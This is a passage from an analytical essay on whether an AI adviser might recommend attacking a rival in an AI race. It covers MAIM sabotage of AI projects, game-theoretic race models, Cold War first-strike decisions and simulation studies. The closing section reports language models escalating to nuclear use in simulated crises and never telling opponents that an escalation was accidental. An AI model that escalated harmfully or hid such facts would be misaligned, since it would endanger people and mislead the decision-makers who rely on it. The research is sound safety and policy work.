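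*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is the best-known proposal to rely on such attacks. It argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because that state might use a powerful AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

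Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil the training of a new model, for example by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, so they mainly argue for sabotage, and the threat of it, rather than war.

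They also claim that MAIM already describes the world, because AI projects are so hard to protect. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than MAIM, since a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act on an estimate of how close its rival is to a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no tidy solution. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI precisely. He adds that announcing an exact red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it, and that American and Russian leaders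 have often failed to act when someone crossed one.

Suppose one in 20 of the rival's large training runs (the long computations that produce new models) would lead to domination. The state's intelligence agencies recognise nine in ten of the dangerous runs, but they also raise the alarm over one in five harmless ones. A run that they raise the alarm over then has only about a 19 per cent chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, that is enough to justify sabotage but not an air strike, and about four in five acts of sabotage would hit a harmless project. If the rival began four large runs a year, the state would sabotage about nine of them in a decade. If each act of sabotage carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war over the decade would be about 17 per cent.

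Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a state rarely has to carry out a threat that works. But the threat works only if the rival knows which projects would provoke sabotage and can show that it isn't running one. Otherwise the rival could be sabotaged even if it avoided those projects.

It is also unclear what would keep sabotage limited. Mueller had already assessed MAIM with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In his own paper, he observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's, much as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, and the attacker may doubt that it would go that far. Threats of retaliation will hardly deter an attacker that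 also expects to remain anonymous. These factors make sabotage a more believable threat than war, but they also make states more likely to try it, and either side could misjudge how the other will respond.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, gives a mathematical reason why even the fear of a global catastrophe might not stop a race. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI or wait. Neither can attack the other. The symbols are:

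- *V*, the value of AGI that works as intended
- *I*, the cost of building and deploying it
- *π*, the probability that it works as intended
- *D*, the loss that each state suffers if it doesn't, whichever of them deployed it
- *S*, the share of *V* that goes to the state that comes second, which Tan takes to be close to zero.

If *S* is zero, the state that deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − π)*D*. Both face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

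Suppose *I* is 10, π is 80 per cent and *D* is 500. Coming first is then better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a prize of 100, for example, the first state's expected payoff is −30 and the second's is −100, though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

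Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *V* is the value of victory, *I* is the cost of attacking and *D* is the loss from retaliation. A state that holds back keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so *D* no longer cancels out. For a first strike to be worthwhile, *V* must be at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is again 137.5 with these numbers. If *D* rises to 5,000, *V* must be more than 1,260, but the threshold for racing to deploy AGI stays at 12.5. If *D* stays at 500 but the rival's forces are so secure that π is only 10 per cent, *V* must be at least 4,600 for a first strike. The wait-or-strike table follows the same rule. With *I* at 0, *D* at 100 and π at 5/6, the formula gives 20, which was the payoff for a successful strike.

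Tan's conclusion that a shared catastrophe can't deter anyone from deploying first holds only if each state is sure that its rival will deploy. With a prize of 100, deploying is worth −30, while waiting is worth −100 if the rival deploys and 0 if it doesn't. Assuming that the first state to deploy ends the race, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 30 per cent likely to do so. If *D* is 5,000, that threshold rises to 93 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore gives both states more reason to wait, provided each believes the other might. As in the wait-or-strike table, there is one peaceful equilibrium and one disastrous one.

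A state has more reason to race if it trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's only 70 per cent. Coming first then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 50, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would race even if winning brought no other benefit. Both states can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

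The states in the model can't attack each other, so the model supports a military attack only indirectly. A state that expects its rival to deploy might compare racing with bombing. If an air strike were certain to stop the project but carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, it would be worth −50, worse than the −30 from deploying first. If π were only 70 per cent, deploying first would be worth −90 and the air strike would be the better choice. The case for attacking is therefore strongest when AI is so unsafe that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. That is also when both sides have the most to gain from an agreement not to build the AI.

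### What the loser of an AI race could still do

Tan assumes that the loser cannot credibly threaten a second strike because the winner would dominate it in every field, including war. This amounts to assuming that AGI would already have made a disarming strike possible. If the loser's nuclear forces survived, then with a prize of 100 and a loss of 500 from nuclear war, a one-in-five chance of retaliation would cancel out everything the winner could gain by trying to conquer the loser.

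Surviving forces would do less to stop the race itself, since the winner could become much richer without conquering anyone. In the numerical example, the race stops being worthwhile only if the loser can expect about 44 per cent of the value of AGI. Missiles that protect a country's independence can't guarantee it that large a share. A country might therefore still have good reason to race, even though it no longer had to attack to survive.

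Fearon's paper in the Perry World House volume is the fullest defence of the view that the loser could retaliate. He thinks AGI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States. By the same reasoning, a country that AI had made enormously rich could not safely invade a poorer nuclear power.

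To escape this, the winner would need a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon adds some unusual countermeasures to those other strategists propose. A state that feared missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Some of these measures would create serious dangers. New weapons also take time to build and deploy, because even a brilliant design needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions.

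Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything physics allows. If it could, no defence would be worth trying, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AGI research, including one's own.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real danger. The paper compares humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

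This is a good reason to fear superintelligence but a poor reason to attack a particular rival. If nobody can describe the danger, an adviser has no basis for saying whether the chance of domination is 5 or 60 per cent, and those two figures lead to opposite choices in the table. The attacker's own AI would also pose the same danger.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the final advance to superintelligence takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, though a large breakthrough could take it by surprise. It also argues that even an early superintelligence would probably struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks.

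Fearon's argument is strong on conquest but weaker on lesser losses. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that an AI lead might make it easier to seize territory that matters less than national survival. If the state would lose 50 instead of 300 from a rival's lead, an air strike would be worth −65 even if the lead were certain, which is worse than the −50 from accepting it. Sabotage would be better than waiting only if the chance of the rival's lead were above two in three, compared with 11 per cent when the loss is 300.

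### Whether governments would act on the fear

Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, because even a mistaken fear can lead to an attack. He admits that the American government has little control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by promising extraordinary results.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. China might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. If so, sabotage would delay the research it hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. The American AI industry is also a difficult target because it is large and varied.

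Rendall and colleagues are undecided about whether a preventive war would happen. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

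Leaders' doubts that transformative AI is coming may not prevent war for much longer. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. The designers had decided that such AI was coming, so the game is better evidence of what leaders might do if they believed that than of whether they will believe it.

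An adviser also has to judge the rival's aims correctly. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote one researcher's conclusion that the story of a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. If that is right, an American attack could start a war to prevent something China was not attempting. China might be hiding its efforts, but a state would need better evidence than a lack of public signs to put the chance of domination above one in three.

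### Inspection, bargaining and resilience

Comparing only waiting, sabotage and air strikes leaves out the most promising choices. In the next table, the chance of domination is 60 per cent if the state does nothing. Inspected limits on both countries' projects reduce it to 15 per cent, but the state loses 20 in benefits from AI. Resilience means preparing to live with the rival's lead, for example by making sure nuclear forces would survive an attack. These preparations involve a loss of 20 but reduce the loss from the rival's lead from 300 to 50.

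| Response | Value | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −180 | The rival's project fails, or the rival doesn't abuse its lead |
| Sabotage | −136 | The damage lasts and the rival doesn't escalate |
| Air strike | −104 | The rival can't rebuild and the war stays limited |
| Inspected limits | −65 | The rival agrees and inspectors can see enough |
| Resilience | −50 | The preparations work before the rival gains its lead |

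The values are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but an adviser that recommends attacking should be able to show why neither of the last two responses would work.

Experts disagree about whether inspectors could see enough. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would learn too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work but are more hopeful. They agree that nobody could regulate all of AI this way, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and that inspecting it would reveal little about the rest of the economy. They concede this could change if developers learned to train such a system on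 less hardware or spread the work over many sites.

Satellite pictures show little about what a data centre is computing, so Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in the same volume that countries account for how they use all but a small amount of their computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Brundage notes that past arms-control agreements took years to prepare, so negotiators would have to start early.

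How good inspections need to be depends on how much each side gains from restraint. Katzke and Futerman describe a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But another example in their paper requires far more trust. In that example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. To change that decision, inspections would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent. Imperfect inspections can therefore be enough, but only if both governments see large benefits in restraint.

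Tan also warns that reliable monitoring calms both sides while AGI is far away, but near the end it may show the state that is behind that it is about to lose, and lead it to rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes that the winner share the value of AGI. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the loser about 48 per cent of that value would make each state wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. The winner would still be tempted to keep everything, so the promise to share would need some of the guarantees that could make other promises of restraint believable.

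The state that is behind has some bargaining power before its rival's project succeeds. In the example, sabotage is better for it than waiting, so its threat to sabotage the project is believable, and the rival may prefer admitting inspectors to losing the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat this way. The bargaining power disappears once the rival has its breakthrough, so the state needs inspections, shared access or other benefits to begin while it can still carry out the threat. Brundage would add other incentives, such as making advanced chip sales conditional on compliance, with penalties that increase in clearly defined steps.

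Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed. Such research would make whichever state built much more powerful AI first more likely to know how to control it, but it would not stop that state from deliberately dominating the other.

A country can become more resilient without its rival's consent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare for either country to reach AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason to think losing a sprint need not be fatal. Over the long run, countries compete for the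 benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that limits this harm well could gain an advantage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

This advice conflicts with MAIM on one point. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable, and they suggest that governments formally agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be able to withstand attack. Each policy carries a risk. Rivals may be tempted to stop a vulnerable project because they easily can, and fear of a project they won't be able to stop may lead them to act before its defences are ready.

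A state can avoid some of this conflict by protecting its nuclear forces before its data centres. More submarines at sea, or command systems that hackers can't reach, would reduce what it stands to lose from a rival's lead without making its own AI project harder to stop. These measures would still be useful if the forecast of a breakthrough proved wrong, whereas an attack based on it could not be undone.

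## Compare the conclusion with past decisions on attacking first

Generals and officials recommended first strikes, or worked out how to launch them, long before AI could help. Declassified documents record much of what American presidents knew when they heard these proposals, and how they responded.

### The American lead, 1945–1954

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in 1950 it still had about 300 while the Soviet Union had a handful. Few states will ever have a stronger argument for attacking a rival before their advantage shrinks.

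Even so, American planners doubted that an attack would succeed. In 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that if every bomb hit its target, the offensive would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. But they concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. An adviser that counted only nuclear forces would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union could not retaliate.

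NSC 68, a review of national security policy that President Truman received in April 1950, considered a surprise attack and rejected it. It predicted that the Soviet Union would survive the bombing and still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. That September, Truman told the country in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

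The argument for preventive war revived after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In 1954 a study group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons could threaten American territory. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would betray the country's principles. President Eisenhower had wondered in his 1953 letter to Dulles whether there might be a duty to start such a war, but in August 1954 he told reporters that he considered preventive war impossible and wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

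By then the expected retaliation went beyond an invasion of Europe. A secret study from November 1954 described a hypothetical attack by about 1,000 Soviet bombers in 1957. The study estimated that a high-altitude raid would kill 9.6 million people in American industrial areas if nobody evacuated the cities, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In this scenario, the Soviet Union attacked because it expected an American attack and wanted to strike first.

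Eisenhower rejected attacking the Soviet Union to forestall American decline, but his government kept the option of striking first if it feared that a Soviet attack was coming. In a 1958 briefing published by the National Security Archive, an Air Force officer explained that rejecting preventive war did not oblige the United States to absorb a surprise attack before launching its bombers. American war plans continued to include a preemptive strike on warning of an attack.

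The military estimates and the moral scruples were both reasons to wait in these years, so it is hard to say which mattered more. We can't tell from the record what Truman or Eisenhower would have done if Harmon's committee had predicted an easy victory.

### Kaysen's study of a first strike, 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a settlement by December that would change the status of West Berlin. If fighting there went badly, the main American war plan gave President Kennedy few options other than an attack with more than 3,400 nuclear weapons on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The attack would have killed an estimated 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

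Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, doubted that any president would order this in response to Soviet forces driving back three divisions in Germany. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) sketched a much smaller first strike for use after a major defeat on the ground. Its 88 targets were 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields where bombers could refuel on the way to America, and 16 aiming points at intercontinental missile sites. The attack on the refuelling airfields could wait an hour. To hit the other 62 targets, 41 bombers would have to fly in low and undetected and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would fail to arrive, a figure he called "quite arbitrary", so 55 would have to set out.

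The small number of Soviet missiles made the idea thinkable. A national intelligence estimate issued about two weeks later, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of Soviet launchers that could reach the United States at only 10 to 25, far below earlier estimates. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, told Kennedy on 20 September that usable photographs covered only a tenth of the Soviet Union, so there might be many more missiles. Two other generals at the meeting disputed this. According to the estimate, coverage was good for just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be.

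The same estimate made the threat to Europe look harder to remove. It included 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them facing Europe, and about 75 sites in the western Soviet Union alone. Kaysen appears to have allowed only 25 aiming points for these missiles, though the passage is still partly censored. He suggested attacking the missiles after the first wave, or threatening Soviet cities to stop Khrushchev from using them.

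Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success" but gave no figure. Under the existing war plan, which assigned several weapons to many targets, the average chance that at least one weapon would explode on a given target was 87 per cent. At that rate, about eight of Kaysen's 62 first-wave targets would have survived. A surprise attack might have done better, but even with a 98 per cent chance of hitting each target, the chance of hitting all 62 would have been 29 per cent if failures were independent.

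Kaysen estimated that a few megatons landing on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because New York and Chicago were so crowded. The Soviet force could carry between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so the strike would have had to destroy more than 99 per cent of that force to keep American losses that low.

Kaysen argued in the memo that the plan might be better than the existing one. He wrote that the choice might be between this strike and the full war plan, rather than between "go" and "no-go". The official estimate for the full plan was at least 16 million American casualties. We treat those casualties as deaths and use Kaysen's low figure of 5 million deaths for the strike. A president who counted only American lives should then have struck first if he thought the larger war was more than 31 per cent likely. With 13 million deaths, the threshold rises to 81 per cent.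 Peace was still better than either war, as in the earlier payoff tables.

Kennedy was willing to consider attacking first. In July, according to the notes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961–1963, Volume VIII*, he said the critical point was to be able to use nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did. At the September meeting, Power advised striking first if a general nuclear war was inevitable. The notes record no reply from Kennedy to this, but he asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles.

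The answer came a week later, as Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. Soviet crews on routine standby might need as long as three hours to launch, but those on alert with fuelled missiles needed only five to ten minutes. This was a serious problem for Kaysen's plan, which was meant for use after heavy fighting in Germany, when the crews would probably be on alert. Its first and last bombs would fall as much as 15 minutes apart, which could give those crews time to launch.

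Burr finds that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs tacitly rejected the proposal, which left Kennedy with the massive plan he disliked. Kennedy meanwhile exchanged private letters with Khrushchev to seek a compromise, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. The defeat in Europe that might have led to a first strike therefore did not happen, and Kennedy never had to choose.

In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen called the study a "back of the envelope calculation" and said that its planners had not been very confident in it. He had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, not to carry it out. White House colleagues had objected that writing a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen granted that the objection had some merit, but thought that having only a plan for an enormous strike might make such a strike more likely.

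The memo also described how a false alarm could become self-confirming. If the United States launched its bombers on a warning, then began to doubt it and recalled them, the bombers would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. During that time the country would be weaker than if it had never launched them, so Kaysen feared that officials would be reluctant to admit the alarm was false.

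Any chance of a successful first strike soon disappeared. In 1963 the government's annual study of nuclear war found that both countries would suffer very severe damage even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate", according to the National Security Archive. The general who directed the study thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men were in charge. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was less sure, because he thought a government might push its rival too far if it believed the rival would never use nuclear weapons.

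### China's nuclear programme, 1963–1964

China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so it could not have retaliated with them. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing its nuclear facilities or sending paramilitary forces to sabotage them, and they discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate. A diary entry from June 1963, reproduced in Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014), suggests that a White House meeting touched on a bombing that Washington could pass off as a mistake.

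American intelligence on China's nuclear programme was too poor to support a confident attack. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) drew on many new photographs but reported that gaps in the evidence were too large to judge how far the programme had got. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, probably from a plant at Baotou. The bomb that China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, so destroying the Baotou plant would not have prevented the test.

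Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that an attack would probably delay China's nuclear programme by only a few years, and that the United States might not know about every important site. If a raid on the right plants would have delayed the bomb by five years, but the planners had only an even chance of having found them, the average delay would have been two and a half years. In return, the United States would have risked a conventional war in Asia, perhaps over Taiwan, and the anger of its allies.

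Johnson also thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A small arsenal would not change the military balance much, because China would face overwhelming retaliation if it used its weapons. This was an early version of the argument for resilience against a rival's AI lead.

The advisers did not all agree at first. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help stop China, but it wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the option of bombing China's nuclear facilities if a war with China began for some other reason.

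### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to judge how likely the United States was to attack. Its name, VRYAN, came from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified most of the review in 2015.

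KGB analysts gave the model about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and comfortable at 70, but dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The board reported a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked preemptively within weeks of the score falling below 40. That claim came from intelligence reporting rather than Soviet leaders' own records, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done.

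A single score of this kind depends heavily on how its designers weight the data. If the Soviet Union rated 80 for military power and 20 for economic strength, its score with equal weights would be 50. If analysts raised the weight on the economy to 70 per cent, the score would drop to 38, below the danger line, even though neither side had built or moved a missile.

VRYAN was also based on the assumption that a sufficiently superior United States would be likely to attack. The American record counted against this, since the United States had not attacked between 1945 and 1954, when its lead was much greater. The assumption led the model to treat evidence of the Soviet Union's relative decline as a warning of attack.

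From 1981 the KGB also told officers abroad to watch for direct evidence that an attack was being prepared, such as lights burning late in government buildings or unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters could then read these reports as confirming its fears and ask for more.

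In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised American intelligence analysts for dismissing Soviet fear too confidently in their 1984 estimates.

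The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent during the exercise. There is therefore stronger evidence that VRYAN encouraged Soviet fear than that it nearly caused a war.

### How often fear of attack starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. This excluded wars for conquest and wars against a more distant threat. Of 67 wars between states since 1816, three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

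Even these three are open to dispute. Fearon found no European leader in July 1914 who thought that one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. If he is right, the First World War is a doubtful example.

Reiter suggests that preemption is rare partly because the state that strikes first pays a political price. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir decided against a preemptive air strike, partly because Israel would need American help and did not want to look like the aggressor. In the payoff table, a state that is certain of an attack should strike first. Meir's decision was reasonable because she had to consider how an ally would respond, which the table leaves out.

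Reiter's count is good evidence that most wars have other causes, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the fear of attack is once a crisis begins. To measure that, we would need to know in how many crises a state expected to be attacked. Three preemptive wars out of 60 such crises would be a rate of 5 per cent, while three out of six would be 50 per cent. The count also doesn't measure how much harm preemptive wars do, and one of them, the First World War, was among the deadliest wars in history.

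### Attacks that went ahead

The most relevant attacks from the last 60 years had targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

| Attack | The target's power to retaliate | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Large conventional forces, but many aircraft parked in the open | Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the first day and won the war in six |
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Conventional forces already fighting Iran | Iraq did not retaliate directly, but expanded its secret nuclear work |
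| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear facilities, June 2025 | Ballistic missiles and drones | Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel; a larger war followed in 2026 |

Israel's attack in 1967 nearly destroyed Egypt's air force. Yet the CIA had judged that Israel would probably win even if Egypt struck first. It expected Israel to control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if Israel struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did. The military advantage of striking first was therefore smaller than the result suggests, although more Israelis would have died if Israel had waited.

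The strikes on Iran are a better guide to preventive attacks, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and so was not about to use one. Early US estimates of the delay to its programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Inspectors could not account for the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had held before the attack. The attackers badly damaged the sites they knew about, but the United States was fighting Iran again the following year.

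The threat of non-nuclear retaliation can also deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and the United States ended the crisis with a negotiated agreement instead.

States also sometimes attack first when the target is not weak. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although its leaders knew that American industry was far larger and that they would probably lose a long war. An oil embargo was draining Japan's strength, and they gambled on a quick success followed by a settlement. They reasoned much as the argument from decline recommends, and the result was ruin. American retaliation took years to reach Japan in full force, but a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate within an hour, which makes it much harder to hope that the war will end before the retaliation arrives.

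China's attack on American forces in Korea also shows the danger of relying too much on nuclear deterrence. The United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and China had none, but Chinese leaders correctly expected the war to stay limited. Nuclear weapons have been better at preventing attacks that threaten a country's survival than attacks on its troops abroad.

### How far the record can guide an AI adviser

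No state has ever launched a first strike to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. That is encouraging, but the record is short, because a second state acquired nuclear weapons only in 1949. Even if the chance of such a strike had been 3.8 per cent each year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of none in 77 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years would be about 69 per cent. The true risk is probably much lower, but the absence of a strike is not enough to show this.

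The record also has a survivorship problem, because it includes only disasters that left people able to study them. Suppose that three crises had each carried a 50% chance of a war that ended civilisation. Any historians working afterwards would find that leaders had shown restraint all three times, and could easily mistake luck for good judgement.

The cases provide little direct evidence about what leaders do when a disarming strike looks almost certain to succeed. Harmon's committee expected the Soviet army to fight on, Kaysen could offer only a "fair" chance, and the officials who studied China didn't know where all the important plants were. The presidents who declined to attack might have chosen differently given convincing evidence that q was 95 per cent. The record is therefore better evidence for the models' result that poor odds favour waiting than for any claim that leaders would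 refuse good odds.

The presidents also weighed more than the odds. Truman and Eisenhower cared how an attack would look to Americans and their allies, and Ridgway thought it plainly wrong. In July 1961, Kennedy heard a briefing on a future nuclear war that killed at least 48 million Americans. He said to Rusk, possibly after this briefing, "And we call ourselves the human race." An AI adviser might give these concerns no weight unless somebody had included them in its goals.

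An AI adviser might also remove the vagueness that made it easy to wait. If it had turned Kaysen's "fair probability" into 84 per cent, that would have been just above the 5/6 (about 83 per cent) at which striking a waiting rival becomes the better choice in the payoff table. The estimate would have rested on the same incomplete photographs of the Soviet Union and the same arbitrary assumption about lost bombers, but a president might have found it harder to explain why he was ignoring a specific number.

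## Check how the AI adviser reasons

Whether an AI adviser recommends an attack depends on how well it reasons and on the question it is asked. Researchers have tested both by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lead countries through simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated unpredictably, and that in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Some justified their moves with arguments about deterrence and striking first. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Those models are now far out of date, but later studies have also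 found that results depend heavily on the scenario.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, as in the wait-or-strike table. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

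Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising its action by one to three steps. The accident was disclosed only to the model whose action had been raised. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model disclosed to its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Models also tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

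In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. In 76 per cent, the escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Nuclear pressure rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats. After actual nuclear use, they de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix.

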